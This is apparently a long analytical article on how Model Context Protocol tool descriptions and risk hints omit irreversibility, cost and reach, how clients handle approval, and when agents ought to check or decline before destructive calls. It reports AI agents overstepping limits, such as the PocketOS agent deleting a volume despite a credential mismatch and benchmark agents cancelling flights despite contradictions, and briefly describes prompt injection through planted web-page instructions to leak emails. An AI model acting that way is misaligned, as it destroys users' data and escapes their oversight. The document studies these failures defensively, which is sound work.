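| Shi and colleagues | Tool descriptions and code | Yes | Yes, but for lasting changes mainly where the text implies read-only |
| Li and colleagues | Project documentation and code | Only where the code does something undocumented | Yes, for behavior missing from the documentation |
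| *From Docs to Descriptions* | Tool descriptions and code | Yes | Yes, with one general category for side effects |
| Hasan and colleagues | Tool descriptions only | No | Yes, but side effects are not among the criteria |

### Irreversibility

None of the four studies counted how many descriptions fail to mention that an action is irreversible, but there are examples of this omission in individual tools.

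Shi and colleagues found a tool that submits orders to the MAX trading exchange. According to its description, "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution." The code contains no such prompt and sends the order immediately. The false claim is worse than not mentioning confirmation at all, because an agent that is unsure about an order could reasonably call the tool and expect the user to catch any mistake. Once another trader has accepted the order, the agent can't take it back.

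Another tool's description reads "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database." The code runs any query it receives and then commits the result. A database can normally discard uncommitted changes, so the automatic commit removes the easiest way to undo a mistake. The developer might have meant "safely" in some narrower sense, but a model has no way to determine that.

PayPal's official "create_invoice" tool has a true but incomplete description, which Hasan and colleagues quote in full: "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." A reader can't tell from this whether PayPal notifies the customer or whether the sender can withdraw the invoice.

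### Cost

Nobody has counted how often tool descriptions leave out prices either. The closest category is resource overconsumption, but Shi and colleagues define it by the use of processors, network capacity and disk space, so a call that costs five dollars and takes a millisecond would not obviously qualify.

A community tool quoted by Hasan and colleagues, "maps_place_details," has the description "Get detailed information about a specific place." If the map service behind it charges for each lookup, as commercial ones often do, an agent could check 500 restaurants without being told that it is spending money. An agent that isn't told about a quota also has no reason to limit its searches. The researchers replaced their benchmark's original search tool because it depended on a service with 250 free searches a month, too few for 55 web tasks that each needed several searches.

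Vague parameters can also cost money. The description of a Yahoo Finance tool required either a "period" or "start and end," but didn't properly define the last two. Hasan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented story about a financial firm, in which a model requests several years of share prices to answer a question about one month, and the user pays for the model to process all of it. Both the original description and a corrected version are real.

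The trading server longport-mcp involves larger sums. Li and colleagues report that its documentation omits the functions "submit_order" and "cancel_order." A model can infer from the name "submit_order" that money is at stake, but a person who installed the server after reading its documentation may not have known that it could trade.

### Reach

The studies contain no count of descriptions that omit how much an action affects, but Li and colleagues found a clear example in mcpx-py, a framework for building MCP software. An undocumented function named "killtree" takes the ID of a running program and stops that program and every program it has started, directly or indirectly. The request looks the same whether it stops one program or fifty, so the caller would have to list the dependent programs first to know how many will stop.

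A tool can also send data to outsiders without disclosing it. Shi and colleagues describe a tool with the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR," whose code uploads the file to another company's service. The researchers treat the description as a false claim that the conversion happens locally. But "local" could just as well describe the file, which would make the description true but incomplete. The harm to a user who converts a confidential contract is the same on either reading.

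### Why developers leave these facts out

Developers have an incentive to write descriptions that get their tools selected. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, showed that some edits to a description greatly increase how often models use the tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* reports an experiment with competing servers that did the same job, where the server with a description written to the paper's standard had a 72% chance of being selected, against a baseline of 20%.

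*MCP Tool Description*, a guide for developers from the software vendor Archestra, warns that hedges such as "may be useful for" make a model less likely to choose a tool. It also criticizes descriptions that leave out when not to call a tool, so it doesn't recommend hiding problems. But a developer who deletes every cautious phrase could easily delete a warning such as "may also remove linked records."

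It isn't clear that honest warnings would actually cost a tool its users. In another experiment in *From Docs to Descriptions*, more complete information raised the selection rate by 5.9 percentage points. That information covered parameters and return values as well as side effects, so the effect of a warning alone remains unknown. (Some developers omit effects in order to deceive, which is a different problem.)

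Many omissions are probably unintentional. According to *DADL* (2026), a proposal for a new way to describe tools, most MCP servers are thin wrappers around existing web services, with definitions translated mechanically from the service's documentation. Anything that documentation leaves out or puts on another page is also missing from the tool description. A mechanical translation of Railway's page on volume deletion would have included the word "permanently" but not the loss of the backups, which Railway mentioned elsewhere.

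Other descriptions were originally written for programmers. The standard Python software for MCP can take a tool's description from the docstring, a comment at the top of a function. Programmers write docstrings for colleagues who, unlike a model, can read the code underneath. If there is no docstring, the tool has no description. Shi and colleagues suggest this is one reason 2,170 tools had none.

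Shi and colleagues found that 183 servers, about 8% of the sample, accounted for 60% of all the inconsistencies, and that tools on the same server tended to share the same type of error. Correcting a small number of projects would therefore remove most of the known cases.

Space is another constraint, because the user pays for every token (a word or piece of a word) of description sent to the model. Atlassian's *MCP Compression* puts the descriptions of a single large server at 10,000 to 17,000 tokens or more per request, and the company offers a program that cuts this by 70% to 97%. Atlassian has a product to promote, but the pressure to keep descriptions short is real. One sentence about reversibility adds perhaps 15 tokens, which is trivial for one tool but less so for a client that loads several hundred.

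Developers also get little feedback about a missing warning. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 16 reported issues in which developers had declared or registered a tool incorrectly, for example with a faulty name or schema. People report errors like these because they can make a tool unusable. A tool without a warning still works, so there is little to report until an agent causes a side effect the warning would have covered, and even then the user may blame the agent.

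Finally, many effects happen inside another company's service. Nearly half of the sensitive operations in Shi and colleagues' sample were network requests, and neither the developer nor DCIChecker can determine from the tool server's code what the recipient does with them. The recipient can also change its behavior at any time. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway introduced a 48-hour delay on deletions. Any third-party tool description that had correctly warned of immediate deletion then became false, even though the tool itself had not changed.

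## Risk labels in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol's annotations include four true-or-false labels that describe a tool's risks. The client, which is the software around the model, can use these labels to decide whether to ask the user before running the tool. It needs them because it is ordinary software and can't interpret a sentence such as "This also deletes the backups" as a model can.

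### The four hints and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol's schema defines the labels as follows:

| Label | Meaning if true | Value if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may perform destructive updates; if false, it only adds things | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
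| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The destructive and idempotent labels only matter for tools that are not read-only, since a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything.

By default, the protocol treats a tool with no labels as one that may change or destroy data, may have additional effects each time it runs, and may reach the outside world. If the defaults were reversed, a deletion tool would look harmless whenever its developer forgot to label it. With the actual defaults, forgetting leads at most to an unnecessary question to the user. But harmless tools without labels also look dangerous. The protocol's example weather tool, "get_weather", has no labels, so a client that follows the defaults has to treat it like "delete_volume".

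In the schema, the opposite of "destructive" is "additive", so the label doesn't indicate whether an action can be reversed. Overwriting a page on a wiki that keeps old versions is destructive, even though anyone can restore the page. A developer could label a tool that sends email as non-destructive because it only adds a message, but a sent email can't be taken back.

Some guides define the label differently. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* tells developers to set it when a tool can have irreversible or hard-to-reverse outcomes, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, also explains it as "irreversible". By that definition, the email is destructive but the wiki edit is not. OpenAI's definition is arguably more useful, but a client can't determine from the label which definition the developer followed.

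Developers also disagree about what counts as the outside world. Outreach, which sells software for sales teams, labels all its tools open-world because they connect to the company's own servers. OpenAI says a tool confined to a private account can be labeled closed-world even if another company hosts the account. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, "external" may mean outside the company network or outside the user's machine, depending on where the server runs.

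### Labels from untrusted servers

Nothing stops a developer from labeling a tool read-only and having it delete files. Under the protocol, clients therefore must not base decisions on labels from servers they don't trust. According to the blog post, when the labels were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even the display title. As a compromise, the protocol's maintainers called all the labels hints, required clients to distrust them by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

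A client that follows the rule and ignores a tool's labels falls back on the defaults, which are already the most cautious values, so it loses only the labels that would have marked the tool as safer. A client could reasonably accept warnings from any server but accept assurances of safety only from servers it trusts, because a false "destructive" label leads to an unnecessary question to the user, while a false "read-only" label could lead to lost data.

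The harder problem is deciding which servers to trust. In practice, according to the blog post, most clients trust any server the user has installed. Such a client will trust all of a server's labels even if the user installed it just to try it out. Even a trusted developer's labels can be wrong, because honest developers mislabel tools for the same reasons that they write incomplete descriptions.

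### From the server to the client

A server sends a tool's labels with its description. The client can show the labels to the user, copy them into the model's context, or use them to decide whether to ask for approval, but the protocol doesn't require it to do any of these.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source clients to see what the clients do by default. Twenty-five were applications, such as coding assistants, and 16 were software kits for building agents.

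| What the client does before an ordinary tool call | Number of clients | Role of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 7 | Visual Studio Code skips the question for tools labeled read-only |
| Applies a rule based on the labels | 1 (Codex CLI) | They decide whether the user is asked |
| Lets a language model judge the call | 1 (Qwen Code) | No fixed rule |
| Runs the call without approval | 32 | None |

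Labeling a tool destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41 clients. Some of these asked the user for approval with or without the label, and the rest didn't ask in either case.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, is the exception. It asks the user before running a tool unless the developer has labeled the tool either read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. A tool that adds a note to a local list can run without a question if it is labeled non-destructive and closed-world. A tool that sends email triggers a question even if it is labeled non-destructive, because it reaches the outside world. Labels can only remove questions, so Codex CLI treats a tool labeled destructive the same as one with no labels.

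AI agents did the tracing for this study, so the results call for some caution. However, a second agent from a different company independently traced 20 of the clients and reached the same result each time. The researchers also ran seven clients against a test server, and the clients' approval requests matched the findings from the code. The results describe default settings, which users can change.

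According to Outreach's documentation, most clients approve read-only calls automatically. That is true of this sample, but mostly because 32 of the 41 clients would also approve a deletion automatically.

Commercial clients are harder to check because their code is not public. OpenAI says that labels help ChatGPT and Codex choose when to ask for confirmation. But in the forum thread *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, users report that ChatGPT showed a "write" badge and asked for permission on every call to tools they had labeled read-only. In another thread, *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, a developer reports that ChatGPT on the web and on iPhones asked for confirmation before calling a deletion tool labeled destructive, while ChatGPT on Android blocked the call before it reached the server. These are users' own reports and may describe temporary bugs,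 but they show that a developer can't predict from the label alone what a user will see.

In *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, a guide for its code editor Visual Studio Code, Microsoft warns developers not to assume that a tool labeled read-only will run without approval. The session's permissions, the organization's policy and earlier approvals also affect whether approval is needed. This is compatible with what Yao and colleagues found, since they looked only at a fresh installation.

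Some clients also use the labels to save time. According to *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex CLI runs tools labeled read-only in parallel. Vaughan reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also uses the label to decide what to run in parallel. The speedup gives developers a reason to label harmless tools, while the approval rules alone give them little reason to do so. It also rewards developers who apply the label to tools that are only nearly read-only.

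### From the client to the model

A model sees a label only if the client copies it into the text it sends the model. OpenAI's documentation comes closest to saying that its models see labels. It lists them among the information about a tool that "the model uses" to decide whether and how to call it. OpenAI's plugin rules also require correct labels so that "the model and users understand" whether an action is safe. Neither page explains in what form the labels reach the model, and a developer can't count on other clients passing them on.

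Users may not see the labels either. According to the protocol's March 2026 blog post, no client let users filter tools by label or displayed the labels in its approval prompts. Vaughan describes ChatGPT showing "READ" or "WRITE" badges in its developer mode, but these give much less information than all four labels. A developer who wants the model to know that a deletion is permanent should therefore say so in the description, even if the tool has a destructive label.

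### How many tools have labels

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a census of the labels in use. They started from a copy of the official MCP registry made on July 27, 2026, which listed 18,688 different servers. About half could only run on a user's own machine, and they left these out because querying them would have meant running unknown software. They asked the other 9,234 for their tool lists. Nearly half of those couldn't be reached, but 4,838 listed at least one tool, for a total of 98,291.

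At first sight the labels look popular, since 74.0% of the tools had at least one. But a single publisher, named pipeworx-io in the registry, supplied 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0%, and every one of them had all four labels. The picture without that publisher is quite different:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one label | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four labels | 61.7% | 30.3% |
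| No labels | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A destructiveHint that applies, because the tool is not read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The right-hand column better reflects what developers in general do. The combination of read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world labels appeared on 39.9% of all tools, but on only 7.3% of tools from publishers other than the largest. Trofimov and Novikov treat this combination as the largest publisher's template and caution that a label's presence is weak evidence that anyone chose it.

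Developers set destructiveHint on 65.8% of all tools, but most of those tools were also labeled read-only, which makes destructiveHint meaningless. Only 12.9% had a meaningful destructiveHint, and about three quarters of these were labeled *not* destructive.

Trofimov and Novikov read the declarations but called no tools, so they can't say which labels were true, and the 3.1% is not an estimate of how many tools can destroy something. A client that followed the defaults would also have to treat tools with no labels as possibly destructive. That would bring the share to at least 29% (the 3.1% plus the 26.0% with no labels), or about half excluding the largest publisher's tools.

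Yao and colleagues identified destructive tools by reading the source code of a sample of 1,000 servers. They estimate that 70% of these tools have neither a destructive label nor any confirmation step in the server, and that another 20% have the label but no confirmation. Both estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 88% for the first. The researchers also counted sending a message as destructive, so some of the 70% may be email tools that their developers labeled correctly under the schema's narrower definition. Even so, most destructive tools seem to lack the label.

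### What would happen if clients followed the defaults

Because the defaults treat unlabeled tools as risky, clients could protect users from these tools without any work by the tools' developers. To estimate how much this would help, Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of 25 client applications and checked whether a person would have to approve the call. In 60.7% of pairs, the client would require no approval. If every client asked for approval before calling any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, that figure would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools whose labels declare them safe.

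The drawback is many unnecessary questions. The researchers' software had also flagged tools that looked destructive but turned out not to be. The client would ask the user in 82.6% of the pairs involving those tools, up from 32.5%. People who have to approve harmless calls all day are likely to stop reading the prompts, and the calculation doesn't account for that.

The estimates give every client equal weight, regardless of how many people use it, so they don't show how often unapproved deletions happen. Adding seven closed-source applications, which the researchers judged from documentation, lowers the current estimate of 60.7% to 47.5%. The researchers' software also missed many destructive tools. Including those raises the 5.4% estimate to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients, though the improvement would still be large.

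### What the labels leave out

Suppose the developer of "delete_volume" labels it as carefully as the protocol allows:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

A client can tell from these labels that the tool may destroy something and that repeating the same call would do no further harm, but not whether anyone can recover the data. The 48-hour delay that Railway introduced after the PocketOS deletion made a mistaken call far less serious, but the correct labels stayed the same.

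The labels also don't show how many people or records a tool affects. Deleting one item from a shopping list and deleting a company's customer database both count as destructive, so a client that has only the labels must treat them alike. The "open-world" label describes what kind of thing a tool interacts with, so a message to one outside customer and a message to all of them get the same label.

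The labels also omit price, which can make them misleading. A developer can truthfully label a paid restaurant lookup read-only because it changes nothing in its environment. However, the read-only label is the one most likely to let an agent run the tool hundreds of times without asking anyone.

Trofimov and Novikov reach a similar conclusion from their work on interrupted workflows. None of the labels specifies how a client can check whether an earlier call succeeded or how to undo it. The labels also don't fully express any of the eight capabilities that the researchers consider necessary to rule out failures in interrupted workflows.

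### One tool for SELECT and DROP

A label describes a tool, but the danger often lies in the arguments. The Model Context Protocol's documentation includes a suitable example, a tool named "execute_sql" with the description "Execute SQL on Google Cloud Spanner". SQL is the standard language for working with databases, and Spanner is a database service. The tool takes a region and a "query" parameter, which can contain any text. The example has no labels, so suppose that its developer wants to add them and considers three queries:

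```sql
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE id = 7;
INSERT INTO customers (name) VALUES ('Ada');
DROP TABLE customers;
```

The SELECT query looks up one customer's name. The INSERT query adds a customer, and running it again adds another, assuming the database gives each new row its own ID. The DROP query removes the whole table, and running it again changes nothing because the table is already gone.

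| | Read-only? | Destructive? | Idempotent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| INSERT | No | No | No |
| DROP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correct labels for the whole tool | No | Yes | No |

The last row follows from the definitions. The tool is read-only only if every query it accepts is read-only, and idempotent only if every query is idempotent. It is destructive if any query may be. The resulting labels describe none of the three queries. They also match the defaults, so even a developer who works them out carefully gives the client no new information.

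As with Google Cloud's similar tool, these labels lead a cautious client to ask the user to approve every lookup. After approving fifty lookups, the user may approve a DROP command just as routinely. A developer who gets complaints about these requests might be tempted to label the tool read-only, and Visual Studio Code would then, by default, run the DROP without asking the user.

A better solution is to offer separate tools for reading and changing data, as Google Cloud does. The server must then enforce the separation, for example by having the reading tool log in to the database with an account that can't change anything. Otherwise, the agent could send a DROP statement to the "read-only" tool and the database would run it.

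A client could also inspect the query itself and ask the user for approval only when it finds a word like DROP. This catches obvious cases, but some databases let a SELECT query call a stored function that changes data, so a query that starts with SELECT isn't necessarily harmless. Even a read-only SELECT can be expensive if it scans a huge table on a service that charges by the amount of data read.

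### Earlier systems for labeling effects

HTTP avoids part of this problem by attaching the label to each request. A program reads a record with GET, which counts as safe, and removes it with DELETE, which is idempotent but not safe. Both requests can go to the same address, and any software that relays them can tell them apart. In MCP, every call uses the same kind of request, "tools/call", and the labels are attached to the tool as a whole. HTTP still relies on developers to follow the rules, since nothing prevents a website from deleting a record in response to a GET request.

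In 1988, the programming language researchers John Lucassen and David Gifford described a type-and-effect system, in which a compiler works out what kind of value each piece of a program returns, what side effects it may have and which region of memory those effects may touch. They wanted to find out which pieces could safely run at the same time, and Codex CLI now uses the read-only label for a similar purpose.

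Their system could also handle effects that depend on an argument. A function that applies another function to every item in a list has whatever effects that other function has, and the compiler can work them out for each use. "execute_sql" would need a label that depends on its argument in the same way. The compiler derives the effects from the code, and may overstate them but never understates them. An MCP client can't derive a tool's effects this way because the tool's code usually runs on someone else's computer, so the client has to rely on what the developer declares.

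### Proposals for new labels

By March 2026, the protocol's community had five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Three were each for a single label: "unsafeOutputHint", "secretHint" and "trustedHint". The fourth was for a broad set of labels to help with governance and user interfaces. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the fifth, on trust and sensitivity, in response to gaps they had found when running MCP in their own products.

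Much of this work is about data theft rather than accidental damage. A tool that searches emails is fairly safe on its own. But if the same agent can also read web pages and send messages to outsiders, an attacker may be able to make it leak the emails by planting instructions in a page. Labels for private data and untrusted content would let a client notice when one session combines these abilities, which no label on a single tool can show.

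The protocol now has an interest group for these questions, with facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI and other members from Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 20, 2026, lets the group make recommendations but not binding changes. One draft on its agenda, "Tool Resolution (preflight checks)", is relevant to the SELECT and DROP problem. The group is also considering whether the protocol should have runtime annotations, which could change from one call to the next. If a client could submit a query in advance and get labels for that call, it could allow the SELECT and ask the user about the DROP. The server would have to analyze the query correctly, but it is better placed to do so than the client.

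None of this has yet changed the four hints. The Model Context Protocol's list of changes for its July 2026 revision doesn't mention them.

### The case for a small set

The blog post argues for keeping the number of labels low and suggests questions to ask about each new proposal. The most important is how a client would behave differently if it received the label. This question comes from Jonathan Hefner, one of the protocol's maintainers, who objected to an early draft of the governance labels because he couldn't see an answer. Each existing hint passes this test, since a client can skip asking for confirmation before using a read-only tool, warn the user about a destructive one, retry an idempotent one, or be wary of what an open-world tool returns.

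According to the post, a proposed label that is useful only when true also needs something to enforce it, such as access permissions or a sandbox that limits what the tool can touch. A company that runs both the server and the client doesn't need a standard label, since it can put its own in a field named "_meta". Other companies' clients can't interpret that field, but using it is an easy way to test an idea before proposing it as a standard.

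Low use of the existing labels is another reason for caution about adding new ones. Vaughan describes a vicious circle in which developers skip labels because most clients ignore them, and clients ignore labels because most developers skip them. A new label would face the same problem. Some companies are trying to break the circle. OpenAI says that wrong or missing labels are a common reason for rejecting plugins. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes how the company, which connects agents to business software, has its developers declare each action as read, write, delete, search or execute, and then generates the standard labels automatically. This saves work, but "execute" is no more informative than the labels on "execute_sql".

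Demand for risk labels also varies. The blog post describes developers of autonomous agents who find confirmation prompts a nuisance and rely on sandboxes instead. It also describes companies that want many more labels than the protocol has.

The case for a recoverability label is stronger than for most others. It easily passes Hefner's test, because a client could ask the user before a permanent deletion but allow one with a 48-hour recovery period. Price is harder to label, because a true-or-false label wouldn't distinguish a cent from a thousand dollars, and the price of a database query depends on its arguments.

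## Deciding on a call whose consequences are not stated

When neither the description nor the labels cover a call's consequences, the agent still has other sources of information. The PocketOS agent could have found most of what it needed in the documentation and through one harmless query.

### What a model can know without the description

The tool's name is the nearest of these sources, and models rely on it heavily. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced each function's name with "func" and a number but kept the description. Agents did slightly worse on one of three datasets and failed severely on the other two. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that small models in particular choose tools mainly by name.

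A name like "delete_volume" doesn't show whether anyone can recover the data, and other names make tools seem safer than they are. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 MCP tools by whether the caller can undo their effects. One suggestion from an AI-assisted review of the ratings was to rate "browser_find" as read-only, but the tool has an option to write its output to a file.

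Training gives a model general knowledge of widely used services but only patchy knowledge of the consequences of calling them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that none of the tool-use datasets it reviews records what a call does to the world. A model trained on these datasets can learn to write a correct call without learning whether the call was necessary or safe to repeat.

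Training knowledge also goes out of date. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 270 recent changes to popular Python libraries and asked 11 models to write code for the new versions. Of the programs that adopted the change, 43% ran when the model had only a short description of it, and 66% when the model also had the full documentation. Some of the failed programs still used the old functions. The models were mostly small or old, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so current ones probably do better. But outdated code usually produces an error message, while an outdated belief about how long a provider keeps deleted data does not.

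An agent's training provides little information about a company's private tools beyond analogies to similar ones. Documentation can provide the missing information if it exists and the agent reads it, but reading it isn't always enough. In *Learning from Execution* (2026), models that received every page they needed about private libraries improved only a little. The pages helped the models find the right functions but often didn't help them use those functions correctly.

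A model that knows a service perfectly may still not know how a particular customer has set it up. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a storage service called S3, which keeps files in "buckets". If the customer has turned on versioning, a simple delete request only puts a marker in front of the file, and the customer can restore the previous version, as AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* explains. If the customer has suspended versioning, the same request can replace the stored content with the marker, and the content is then lost, according to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*. The agent has to look up the bucket's settings to know which will happen.

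Read-only queries and dry runs (calls that report what an action would do without doing it) are the best sources for such local facts. They have two weaknesses. The situation can change between the check and the call, for instance if a colleague starts using a volume that was idle a minute earlier. And some of the relevant facts aren't in the system at all. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exactly undoing an action:

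- someone recorded the earlier state in full;
- the agent can write that state back without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

A query may settle the first two, but it can rarely show what outsiders have seen. Restoring the earlier state can also cause new damage. In one of the pair's tests, an agent created a database table and another user then added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database to its earlier state but also erased the other user's row.

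Finally, an agent can learn from the results of earlier calls. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) gave models tools with meaningless names and no descriptions. GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks after it had tried the tools, studied the results and written its own descriptions, which took about three and a half rounds on average. These were tasks like fetching the weather or computing the area of a polygon, where a wrong call does almost no harm. An agent would have to delete volumes to learn about "delete_volume" this way, and it still couldn't tell from a result of "true" that the backups had gone too.

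### Operational ambiguity

The description therefore doesn't set the limit on what an agent can know. The limit is everything the agent can observe through its tools, including the results of checks it hasn't yet run. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, defines the situation in which what the agent observes is too little to act on. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories, meaning two possible courses of events up to now. $\Gamma_{\mathcal{I}}(h)$ is what the agent observes of $h$ through the interface $\mathcal{I}$, and $\mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}_{\tau}(h)$ is the set of next actions that fit both the rules of the task $\tau$ and the requirements of safety. There is operational ambiguity when

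$$\Gamma_{\mathcal{I}}(h) = \Gamma_{\mathcal{I}}(h') \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}_{\tau}(h) \cap \mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}_{\tau}(h') = \varnothing$$

The two histories look the same to the agent, and no action is safe in both. Wang's main example is a request that times out, so the agent can't tell whether it took effect.

The same thing can happen before a first call. Suppose an agent looks after an online shop's server at night. The disk will be full by midnight, and the shop will then stop working. The agent can make room only by deleting one old volume, which holds either temporary files or the only copy of last year's orders. The agent should delete the volume if it holds temporary files, but leave it alone if it holds the orders. The agent has no tool that shows what is on the volume, and nobody is awake to ask.

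No model, however capable, can guarantee the right choice here, because it observes the same thing in both cases. It therefore makes the same choice in both, and that choice is wrong in one of them. A more capable model might make a better guess, for example that old volumes on servers like this one usually hold temporary files. It would then be right more often, but it would still delete the orders whenever the guess was wrong.

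Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the model deletes the volume 70% of the time, it does so in both cases, so it is right 70% of the time in one and 30% in the other. The two figures cannot add up to more than 100%, so in at least one case the model is wrong at least half the time. *ADF-EA* (2026) proves a related result for retries, including random ones. Its two histories stay identical even after the agent has waited and made every available read-only check.

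### Asking, checking and declining

Wang's definition counts asking, checking and declining as actions, which narrows what qualifies as operational ambiguity. If the night agent had a query that listed the files on the volume, running it would be safe in both histories, so there would be no operational ambiguity. There would also be none if the agent could ask the user without the delay doing harm, or could decline because the task can wait. Wang counts a refusal as correct where the task's rules call for one, and doesn't claim that every agent failure comes from missing information.

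By this definition, the PocketOS deletion wasn't a case of operational ambiguity. The agent should have reported the credential mismatch and stopped, whether the volume belonged to staging or to production. A description that omits a call's consequences excuses an agent only if the agent had no reason to ask, check or decline, or no way to do so.

An agent that decides to find out more also has to pick the right source, a problem that *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) calls uncertainty routing. The user knows whether she wants the volume deleted but may not know whether the backups will be deleted with it, so asking her "Are you sure?" doesn't settle that question. The agent would do better to look it up and include the answer when it asks for her approval.

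Agents often proceed when they should hold back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task. The other differs in a single detail, such as a contradiction between two records, and the agent should decline it or ask about it. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

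In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared only during the work, the agent had already received the sign in a tool's result and went ahead anyway. The models were also no more careful when they were about to change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. In one recurring failure, agents canceled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Language models generated the tasks and judged the agents' replies, and each agent tried each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. However, three human reviewers each found at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs well designed.

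Two other studies suggest that noticing a problem and raising it are separate skills. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can to some extent identify ambiguous questions when asked to analyze them, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer them. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), data-science agents worked on tasks with an important detail missing. Some noted the omission while reasoning, but each model told the user its assumption and invited a correction in at most 4% of its final answers. Neither study involved dangerous tools, and the agents in *Ambig-DS* could not ask questions during the task.

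### When a three-minute check is worth it

Whether an agent *should* have checked depends on what the check costs and what it could prevent. Consider an invented case. An agent is about to delete a volume, and there is a 2% chance that other people's data is on it. A check would take 0.05 hours, or three minutes, and would reveal the danger with certainty. If the agent skips the check, its expected loss is the probability of hitting shared data, $p$, times the loss if that happens, $L$. The check is worth its cost $c$ if

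$$pL > c$$

| Loss if the volume holds shared data | Expected loss without a check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.02 hours | 0.05 hours |
| 2.5 hours | 0.05 hours | 0.05 hours |
| 300 hours | 6 hours | 0.05 hours |

An agent that believes the loss would be an hour, perhaps because the provider can restore the volume quickly, has good reason to skip the check. If it knows that people would spend 300 hours rebuilding the data, the check saves 120 times as much time as it takes. The break-even point is a loss of 2.5 hours. This is a simple value-of-information calculation from decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same concept to when an agent should consult its user.

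Both agents in the example have a definite belief about the loss, but a description that doesn't state the consequences gives them no basis for one. Suppose an agent thinks the loss is probably one hour but might be 300, and let $q$ be the probability that it is 300. Its expected loss without a check is then $0.02 \times (1 + 299q)$ hours, which exceeds 0.05 hours once $q$ is above about 0.5%. So the agent should check unless it is more than 99.5% sure that the loss would be small. It can hardly be that sure when the tool's entire description is "Delete a volume."

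The check doesn't need to be very reliable, either. If the loss is 300 hours, a three-minute check that detects the danger only one time in a hundred would still save slightly more time, on average, than it takes.

The decision is harder when checking takes a long time. If the agent had to wait eight hours for someone to wake up, the wait would be longer than the expected loss of six hours, and the formula would favor going ahead. But the formula counts an hour of waiting the same as an hour of other people's lost work, and the people whose data is on the volume haven't agreed to that trade. Unless the deletion is urgent, the agent can leave it until morning.

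### Ignorance, negligence and recklessness

Criminal law has long distinguished people who couldn't have known about a danger from people who ignored it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, a person acts recklessly if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and negligently if he or she "should be aware of" such a risk but isn't. In both cases the conduct must be a gross deviation from what one could expect of a law-abiding or reasonable person, so a small slip is neither reckless nor negligent. The Code covers people and companies, not software, but its distinctions apply well to the example.

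Imagine three agents that each delete the volume without the three-minute check. In every case the true loss would be 300 hours.

The first agent had read the provider's documentation, which wrongly states that customers can restore a deleted volume within an hour, so skipping the check was sensible. The agent acted in ignorance, and whoever wrote the documentation is at fault.

The second agent also believes that the loss would be an hour, but only because another provider works that way. It never opened the documentation, where it would have found a plain statement that deletion is permanent. The agent was negligent because a careful operator would have read about the service before deleting anything on it. Under the Code, a mistake is a defense only if it rules out the state of mind that the offense requires. The second agent's mistake rules out recklessness, because the agent wasn't aware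 of the risk, but not negligence.

The third agent has read that deletion is permanent, and its context includes the 2% chance and the estimate of 300 hours, but it still deletes the volume. This is reckless, even though the deletion will be harmless 49 times out of 50. It isn't "knowing" destruction under the Code, because a person knowingly causes a result only if aware that it is practically certain.

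The third agent's risk is also unjustifiable, as the Code requires for recklessness. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which quotes the Code's reporter, someone with a proper purpose may take even a substantial risk without being reckless. A surgeon's operation is the classic case. The night agent with the full disk might have a similar justification for deleting the volume, but an agent that could have removed the danger in three minutes does not.

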